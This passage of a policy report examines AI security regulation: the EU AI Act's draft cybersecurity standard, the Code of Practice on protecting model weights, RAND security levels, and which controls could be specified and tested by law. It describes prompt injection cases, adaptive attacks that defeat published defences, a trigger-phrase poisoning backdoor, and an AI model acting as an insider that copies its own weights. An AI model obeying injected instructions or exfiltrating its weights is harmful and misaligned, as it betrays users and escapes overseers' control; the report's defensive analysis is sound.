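Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary even after citation. A provider can demonstrate compliance in another way, but Smith considers this more complex and costly. Some manufacturers have an even stronger reason to follow the standards, because EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied them. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on such systems, including security. Smith recounts that radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

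Reading a standard usually costs money as well. DIN, the German standards body, sells the cybersecurity draft from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission notes in its request that people may ask for access to the new ones. If a standard in effect defines what the law requires, small developers should be able to read it without paying.

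### What the draft cybersecurity standard requires

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, May 2026), the draft standard for Article 15(5), covers the five kinds of attack named in the Act, from data poisoning to model flaws.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks. It defines a confidentiality attack as one that extracts or infers sensitive information, including model parameters, by exploiting the system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. This definition covers a competitor reconstructing a model from thousands of its answers, but probably not an employee copying the weights file to a portable drive, which is ordinary data theft. Two-person approval for copying weights is therefore part of the conventional security that the draft leaves to other standards.

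A provider following the draft works in a fixed order. It describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and then the threats that could exploit them, decides which of the resulting risks are relevant, selects measures, and tests them. It documents each step.

A company might sell software that ranks job applicants and retrain its model every month on ratings that client firms upload. The monthly uploads are part of the circumstances. The vulnerability is that nobody checks the ratings before training. The threat might be a recruitment agency that uses a client account to submit 500 false ratings, all praising candidates with a certificate that the agency sells. The risk combines the likelihood of this attack with the harm to qualified applicants who lose interviews.

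The draft organises the measures for each attack under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in security. It means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time, by technical or organisational means, so that the system can keep operating. For data poisoning, the company could complete the headings with the following examples, which the draft does not require.

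| Heading | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept ratings only from verified clients, and reject uploads that lack a record of who made each rating |
| Detect | Compare each month's ratings with earlier months, and flag a sudden rise in the scores of one group |
| Respond | Stop the retraining and return to last month's model |
| Resolve | Remove the false ratings, retrain the model and close the agency's account |
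| Control | Cap the share of training data that any one client can supply, so that an undetected attack has less effect |

The grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five attacks and five headings. It is useful because a provider filling it in has to plan for an attack that succeeds. A company that relied entirely on verifying its clients would have to consider what to do if a verified client lied.

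The grid does not require the company to use any of the measures in the table. The introduction to the draft allows a provider to use alternative measures when specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. The company might conclude that its clients' ratings are too varied to compare statistically, and have an employee read 50 of them each month instead. An auditor could criticise that reasoning, but could not fault the company simply for leaving out the statistical check.

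Whether the draft sets a pass mark matters just as much. The committee promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal, and the draft has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria. If the company planted 500 false ratings as a test and they changed the shortlist for 4% of vacancies, it would have to do further work under a 1% threshold but not under a 5% one.

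The draft's structure suggests that the provider will choose the figure. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up at most part of one page, which leaves little room for thresholds for five attacks on systems as different as exam graders and credit scorers. The draft is also meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management, which has its own draft standard. That standard, described in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two testers could therefore agree that a system meets an objective criterion even if the criterion is far too lenient.

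The draft is therefore best understood as a detailed management-based rule, like the US regulation on chemical accidents. It still improves on Article 15(5), because a provider must examine each kind of attack and give its reasons in a form that someone else can check.

The draft treats generative AI more briefly, covering all related threats in one clause of about a page, without the five headings that the older attacks have. It defines direct prompt injection, in which a user types the malicious instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are hidden in material that the system reads later, such as hidden white text in a CV. A likely reason for the brevity is that a committee can only write down good practice that already exists, and Smith writes that the regulator is asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art".

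### Deadlines that moved before the standards were ready

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products covered by certain existing EU laws. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the Commission's first request for standards set a deadline of April 2025, which would have left providers more than a year to prepare. The replacement request, adopted on 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. By October, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the end of 2026. To meet that target, they asked JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work.

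EU legislators then postponed the requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the requirements were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the preamble include delays in preparing standards and in setting up the national authorities.

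The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply in December 2027 whether or not the cybersecurity standard is ready. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, still listed the standard as under development, along with most of the others. The standard's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If the Commission took as long to cite the standard as it did to cite the one on quality management, the presumption of conformity would begin in mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the requirements apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so delaying publication by more than a few weeks would probably require another extension.

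Until then, a provider that wants more detail has to rely on guidance without legal force. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, for instance, has published a *Cybersecurity guideline* that includes applicable measures and a self-assessment questionnaire.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor with a poorly secured product therefore has a reason to release it in November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. AI products change often enough that few vendors could do this for many years, but attackers would benefit in the meantime.

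The Omnibus also includes a provision on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in Article 12 of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and according to the Omnibus's preamble, the provision is meant to make it more visible.

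The shortcut applies only so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. Suppose the recruitment company sells software that clients install on their own computers. If its declaration covered encryption and security updates but not false ratings in the training data, the duty on data poisoning would remain. The company would still have to show that it had dealt with poisoning, and the unfinished standard is supposed to provide a way to do so. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after those for recruitment systems, so many companies will be preparing for both at once.

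These delays do not affect Article 55, which already applies. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, so no harmonised standard for the largest general-purpose models is being developed under it.

### The Code of Practice defines an attacker

For these models, the Code of Practice takes the place of a standard. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, co-wrote the study that recommended starting with principles and adding rules as practice matures.

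The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and the preamble to the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by an implementing act, which was one way the Code could have gained general validity across the EU. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, but it remains subject to Article 55 and has to show compliance in some other way.

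In Commitment 6, the signatories promise to protect their models adequately against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each company must set a security goal that names the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code describes these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

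This definition supplies part of what Article 55 lacks, because a company can test its security by hiring ten specialists to spend several months trying to reach the weights. If they succeed, the company has not met its goal, however good its documentation is. If they don't, the company has some evidence of security against attackers of that strength, although another team might have found a way in.

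The goal is still modest for the most valuable models. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sorts attackers into five classes, and the Code's outside attacker closely matches the third, which includes criminal syndicates. The top two classes cover the operations of capable states. The Code does require a company to consider other attackers it expects, but the company decides which ones to expect. The attacker's budget is also fixed, so if AI tools make hacking cheaper, €1 million will buy a stronger attack each year, and a company that keeps the same defences will gradually fall below its goal.

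Appendix 4 lists the safeguards. The Code often refers to "model parameters", which are the weights.

| Objective | Safeguards listed |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, limits on shared accounts, a zero-trust architecture (the network trusts no user or device by default), separate guest networks |
| Reduce phishing, malware and exploitation of software flaws | Email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
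| Keep track of every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and places that store them; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module (a dedicated security chip) |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing, in which the processor isolates the data it is working on |
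| Prevent physical access | Entry to data centres for necessary staff only; inspections for unauthorised people and devices |
| Secure the software that can reach the weights | Explicit authorisation of people and programs, with an audit at least every six months; security reviews of code; limits on the rate of output |
| Reduce insider threats | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks of training data for tampering |
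| Check that the safeguards work | External reviews, attacks by hired teams, intrusion detection, a security team that responds to alerts |

Many of these are technical controls, and an engineer could start building some of them from the text alone. Others, such as background checks and staff training, are organisational. The Code is most precise where security engineers have long agreed on good practice. It gives a figure for encryption because cryptographers have a common measure of strength, but it doesn't specify how fast data may leave an interface, because that limit depends on the size of the model and how much output its legitimate users need.

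A signatory can replace a listed safeguard with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, a company might keep its encryption keys in a separate, dedicated hardware device instead of a Trusted Platform Module. The list therefore works as a prescriptive rule for companies that accept it, and the objective as a performance-based rule for those that don't. Unlike a developer under the US state laws, a signatory that departs from the list has to meet an objective that someone else set.

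The main weakness of this design is that somebody must judge whether an alternative is equivalent. That is easy for two ways of storing a key, but much harder if a company proposes closer monitoring of its staff instead of confidential computing, because monitoring may detect a theft only after the weights are gone.

The duty to protect the weights lasts until the company releases them for public download or securely deletes them. This avoids the uncertainty about "unreleased" weights in the US state laws. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little that isn't already publicly available. But as open models improve, the exemption covers more of a company's older models, including those that still handle customers' work.

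The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as people. A model that runs inside a company's systems may have passwords, permission to execute code and access to the servers that store its own weights. If it tried to copy those weights elsewhere, it would be in much the same position as a dishonest employee. The sandboxes in Appendix 4 contain the model partly to reduce this risk.

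The Code and the draft standard cover largely different attacks. The Code's Commitment 6 concerns the theft and unauthorised use of models and, apart from checks on training data, has little on manipulation. The draft standard covers manipulation and leaves ordinary theft to conventional security. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's general-purpose model would consult the draft standard about a poisoned data set or a CV with hidden instructions, while the model's developer would consult the Code about protecting the weights.

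### Baselines from the UK and the United States

The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles that cover a system from its design to its disposal. It intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and related technology. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in spring 2025 and then prepared a full European standard, EN 304 223. The draft was open for public enquiry from 25 September to 24 November 2025, according to ETSI's *prEN 304 223 V2.0.0 (2025-09)* (2025). arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* dates the final standard to December 2025, more than a year before the EU's own cybersecurity standard is due to be published.

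Some of the UK code's provisions name technical controls. Under the code, developers should have separate environments for development and model tuning, backed by technical controls, which resembles the Chinese standard's provision on isolating training. They should also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital that downloads a diagnostic model can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. The comparison would reveal that someone had swapped the file in transit, but not that the developer had trained the model on poisoned data.

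Other provisions, like the EU draft, leave the details open. AI News reports that the ETSI standard requires companies that offer a model to outside customers through an API to apply suitable controls, such as limits on the rate of queries. The standard also treats a model retrained on new data as a new version, which requires fresh security tests. The company still has to decide what the limit should be and what counts as passing the tests.

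Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standard meant to give that presumption, and required them only to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. Their standard is not yet finished. A provider can use the ETSI standard as evidence of good practice, but an authority can still decide that Article 15 requires more.

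In the United States, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems in August 2025. They build on its Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls that federal agencies use for their own systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system, adapts them and adds guidance. NIST's concept paper covers five cases: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Overlays are voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule requires them.

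This approach can be more exact than the European drafts because the catalogue already describes controls in detail. One of them, dual authorisation, requires a system to enforce approval by two people for certain actions and leaves a blank for the organisation to specify which. An overlay for AI developers could fill the blank with "copying model weights". This would be nearly the same as the prescriptive version of the two-person rule, without a legislature having to write it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides a way to make such an overlay binding on AI contractors.

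## Which AI security controls can be specified and tested

A law could already specify several controls that protect model weights, and inspectors could check them. These include two-person approval for copying weights, encryption of stored weights and, in some settings, a cap on outgoing data. Filters against prompt injection and detectors for poisoned data are much less suitable for a legal requirement because they fail against attackers who study them. Limits on what an AI assistant may do protect better than filters, but the right limits depend on the product.

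### Four tests for a control

A law can usefully require a specific control only if the control meets four conditions. Drafters must be able to describe it precisely enough that two engineers working from the text would build much the same thing. An inspector must be able to confirm that it is in place and working. It must resist an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. Finally, it must suit most of the firms the law covers.

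The criterion of fit comes from Coglianese and Lazer's argument that prescriptive rules work best when firms are similar. The criterion of resistance has no real counterpart in their meat-processing example, because bacteria don't study a plant's safety plan to find ways around it, as attackers can with a security control.

A control can pass three of the tests and still be nearly useless. Suppose a law required every email assistant to run a particular commercial filter. The requirement would be exact, an inspector could confirm compliance in minutes, and any firm could buy the product. If attackers could beat the filter by rewording their messages, the law would add little security.

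No control stops every attack, so a control's resistance is measured by how much work it leaves for an attacker who knows about it. For example, recruiting a second employee to get around a two-person approval rule is far harder than rewording a prompt to get past a filter.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scheme from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined a security level (SL) for each of five classes of attacker. The experts helped rate how feasible each of 38 attack vectors was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scheme generally introduces a measure against an attack at the level of the weakest class that scored above 1 for that attack. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

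| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Encryption in use, hardware limits on the rate of output |
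| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND described these lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and some of their requirements would make poor law as written. For example, SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a firewall and an access check on the same server count as one layer or two.

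The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislature that required SL2 would therefore be codifying accepted practice, but to require SL4 it would have to choose between conflicting expert views.

Developers have since adopted the general idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and lists securing model weights among the elements they share. Anthropic designed its May 2025 controls mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers without state backing, a goal that roughly corresponds to SL3.

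Progress beyond that level seems slow. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December, in which two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. If the sources are right, a law requiring SL3 would demand modest improvements from two of the leading developers, and a law requiring SL4 would put both in breach when it took effect.

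Other groups have tried to turn the levels into engineering requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, far more than the ten professionals assumed in the EU's Code of Practice. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the same level.

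NIST is working on its own overlays and took comments on an outline of its predictive AI overlay until February 2026. Such work fills a gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data-centre standards remain useful but do not define model weights as critical data. The standards also assume inspection points that don't exist in the networks connecting AI chips, so companies have to improvise.

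In July 2026, RAND extended its security levels to developers' know-how and identified 44 ways to obtain it. The specialists it consulted rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and technical controls alone cannot close those routes. This suggests that a law should leave know-how out of any list of required technical controls.

### Limits on access and approval by two people

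The simplest way to protect model weights is to let fewer people and programs reach them. A law could cap the number of people with access, and the cap would be exact and easy to check. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the number. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Any figure in a statute would suit some developers badly.

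A better rule would govern how researchers access model weights. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model, and few need the weights file itself. A company can let them do both through an interface without giving them the weights. RAND expects such interfaces to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues go further and put the weights in enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that run only software the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot program interactively inside an enclave. An inspector could test this control by trying to run an unsigned program.

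The inspector would have more trouble with copies of the weights outside the enclave. RAND treats additional, less secure copies as a separate attack vector. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights for the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Testing the main servers would not detect those copies, so a rule on access also needs a rule like the Code of Practice's register of copies.

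Two-person approval is easier to test, because a tester can check that a single login fails. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it cryptographically, by having the company split a secret between two people so that neither of them, nor a thief with one person's credentials, can unlock the weights alone. They consider two-person approval particularly important because private employers cannot vet staff well enough to exclude a sophisticated spy.

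The draft lets each organisation choose which actions need two approvals, with an emphasis on operations that involve the most capable models or their keys. A regulator could write a more specific rule that requires two approvals only for copying weights out of the secure environment. Commercial services could then load the model onto more machines inside that environment without waiting for a person to approve it.

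Two approvers can still collude or be deceived. NIST's guidance recommends rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and warns against requiring two approvals where a delay could endanger the public.

### Encryption in storage and in use

Encryption of stored weights passes all four tests. A law can specify the strength of the cipher, an inspector can examine a drive, and every developer can buy the technology. Knowing which cipher a company uses doesn't help a thief who lacks the key. Drafters can be just as exact about weights in transit. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series on each link between sites, from different suppliers so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the traffic. Both devices must hold a named federal certification.

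Encryption stops protecting model weights when a server decrypts them for use. An attacker who controls the server can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor that even the server's operating system cannot read.

The method depends on attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it is loading and signs the result with that key. A separate key server checks the signature, compares the measurement with a list of approved software, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass. Altering the software changes the measurement, so the server does not release the key. The records of these exchanges would also give an inspector good evidence that the control was in use.

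In mid-2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for securing model weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Gaps remained two years later. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely for part of their protection on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks on the chip. They also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

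Products that build on attestation are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved chips. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real hardware.

A legal requirement for confidential computing would in practice regulate chipmakers, because AI developers cannot add the missing features themselves. New hardware protections take years to design, so a law could require encryption in storage now and encryption in use by a later date, with a precise list of what the chip must protect. If the law required only "confidential computing", a developer could comply with hardware that has known security gaps.

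### A cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If they take up *S* bits and the secure environment lets out at most *R* bits per second, a thief needs at least *S*/*R* seconds to send them out. In 2024, RAND put the weights of the largest models in the terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at a cap of 1 million bits per second the theft would take about 93 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut this to 23 days, which still gives the company time to notice.

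The cap works even if the company never detects the intruder, as long as hardware enforces it and the intruder cannot change the setting. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary controls of this kind in 2025. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the idea, with some considering it extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, and others considering it ineffective and harmful to that work.

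Both groups may be right about different systems. A low cap on outgoing data can work for a research cluster that sends out charts and test scores, but not for a public service. Suppose that a million people use a model at the same moment and each receives 200 bytes of text per second (both figures are invented). The service then sends 1.6 billion bits per second, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in 83 minutes. If the traffic were spread over 1,000 separately capped clusters, a thief who controlled one of them would need 58 days, but the caps would not slow a thief who controlled them all.

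Thiergart and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the weights must be much larger than the output that has to leave. Where that is false, they call for other controls. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning or sending totals instead of raw results. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

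A law would do better to set a minimum time for sending a full copy of the weights out of a research environment, such as 60 days, than to set a maximum transfer speed. Developers with larger models could then allow more traffic. An inspector could verify the limit by sending out a large test file and timing the transfer.

### Filters and training against prompt injection

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, but an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser) receives both as text. Mostafavi (2026) notes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that natural language serves as input, program logic and communication protocol at once. One practical consequence is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy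 agentic AI*).

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases, in a post entitled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as one for a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent this by marking whatever arrives through the form as data, so that the database never executes it. Language models have no such internal boundary between data and instructions. The Centre warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

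*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) provides the strongest experimental evidence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers instead built adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes an input, scores how close it came to success, revises it and tries again. They chose the method most likely to work against each defence and assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

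Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection.

| Approach | Defences | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success against both |
| Training the model to resist | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success in every case tested; 96% |
| Filters that screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three; 71% against PIGuard |
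| Hidden checks that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case; 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often, with success rates on a standard set as low as 1% against the two prompt-based defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A regulator who certified these products on that set would have approved all three. The two remaining defences, which target jailbreaks, did no better against adaptive attacks, which succeeded at least 96% of the time.

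On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time, even with limited information about the target. Their success weakens the objection that the automated attacks had unrealistic help, such as access to a filter's confidence scores.

The study has limits as evidence for regulation. The team tested whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need to defeat it. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the products. Models have also improved since October 2025. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a company would be unwise to remove one. But a law that required a specific filter would give attackers a fixed target, and customers could learn little from a certificate about how the product would handle later attacks.

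### Why a maximum attack rate is hard to write into law

A legislature might require that no more than 1% of prompt injections succeed, without specifying a defence. An attacker could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, which cost almost nothing to send by email, the chance is about 99.996%.

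To keep the chance of a successful attack in 1,000 attempts to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A tester would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that a product met that limit, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Real attempts aren't independent, which further complicates the rule. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a published account of the model's tests) reported that attackers on one benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, so the simple formula overstated the danger on that benchmark. It could understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

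A usable rule would have to fix the number of attempts, what the attackers know and what counts as success. It might say that a team of five specialists with full knowledge of the defence, given two weeks, must fail to make the assistant send any test file to an outside address. The EU Code of Practice defines the attackers that model weights must be protected from in much the same way. The rule would also have to require people to judge the results, because Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be unreliable. Such tests are expensive, and a pass shows only that one team failed to break the product. For an assistant used by millions, that is still much better evidence than a low attack success rate on a public list of attacks.

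### Limits on what an agent may do

Developers use filters and training to help a model recognise or ignore malicious text. Another approach is to assume that some of this text will deceive the model, and to limit the harm it can then do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known design of this type.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted material, such as incoming emails, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks those labels against a security policy before every action.

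Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The program only reads and summarises the messages, and the model that reads the hidden instructions cannot add a step that sends anything. If the user had asked the assistant to send an invoice to a supplier, a false address in an email might still enter the program as data. The software would identify the address as coming from an untrusted message and, under a suitable policy, block the transfer or ask the user.

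A filter estimates whether a text is malicious, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until the estimate is wrong. Rewording doesn't get a forbidden action past CaMeL, because the software that forbids it never interprets the wording. An attacker has to find an error in the software or the policy, and engineers know how to look for such errors and fix them.

On a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also doesn't stop every attack. A malicious email can still make the summary false, because the system allows the agent to produce summaries. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start to give it without reading the requests.

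Simpler limits can also be specified and tested. Qi and colleagues list minimal permissions for each tool, checks before an action, and sandboxes (closed environments for running code). A regulator could turn one of these into an exact rule by requiring an email assistant that has read messages from outside the company to get the user's approval before sending files to a new address. An inspector could then place a test message in the inbox and check whether the assistant waits for approval.

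That rule suits an office assistant but would severely limit a customer service agent, whose job is to answer strangers. A programming agent needs different limits again. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require model developers, hosting services, companies that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control, but few specific limits would make sense for all of them. A statute could require every agent to have enforced limits on its actions and let a regulator set them for each type of product.

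### Data poisoning

An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. This was true even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

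The experiment adds to the case against relying on percentage limits, such as the 5% in China's standard, to keep poisoned data out. But producing gibberish is a mild failure, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would plant a more dangerous behaviour or affect a much larger model.

Methods for detecting poisoned data are weak. The SL5 draft has developers hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review what the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences against poisoning failed in the same way as those against prompt injection. Human review doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers see only the documents that the software flags.

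A law could still require the staging area where outside data is screened. An inspector can confirm that outside data has no other way in, and can submit harmless marked documents to see whether the screening catches them. This test would expose screening that didn't work at all, but would show little about whether it could catch a skilled attacker's documents, which would look different from the inspector's.

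Records of data origin may also be a control that regulators can specify and test. A good record states where each file came from and when the developer obtained it, and includes a cryptographic hash to expose later changes. It cannot show that the file was harmless when the developer collected it. If an attacker edits a public web page the day before a developer collects it, the record will be accurate even though the page is poisoned.

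Records of where training data came from are most useful after someone discovers an attack. If a developer finds 40 poisoned pages from one website, good records let it locate everything else from that site, identify the models trained on it and retrain them without it. Otherwise, it may have to search the whole data set. How well this control works depends on the source of the data. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans can say who made each one, while a developer that collects billions of web pages can record their addresses and dates but cannot vouch for their authors.

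### How the controls score

The rows on weights concern frontier developers, those on prompt injection concern companies that offer AI assistants, and those on poisoning concern anyone who trains a model.

| Control | Exactness | Observability | Resistance | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to weights | Good for approved software, poor for headcounts | Good for known systems, poor for unregistered copies | Moderate; a trusted insider remains a risk | Good if the rule governs the method of access |
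| Two-person approval for copying weights out | Good | Good; a single login should fail | Moderate; collusion or deception can defeat it | Good |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Good | Good | Good while the keys are safe | Good |
| Encryption in use | Moderate; the law must list what the chip protects | Good where attestation works | Moderate; physical attacks remain | Poor until suitable chips are available |
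| Cap on outgoing data | Good if set as a minimum time | Good; an inspector can time a transfer | Good if hardware enforces it | Good for research systems, poor for large public services |
| Filters and training against prompt injection | Good for a named product, poor for a general duty | Good for presence, poor for effectiveness | Poor | Moderate |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Good for one type of product | Good | Good for forbidden actions, poor for permitted ones | Poor across all agents, good within one type |
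| Screening for poisoned data | Good for a staging area, poor for detection | Moderate | Poor | Moderate |
| Records of data origin | Good | Good | Good against later changes, poor against a poisoned source | Good for data from known suppliers, moderate for web data |

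## Where compliance guidance and engineering practice part

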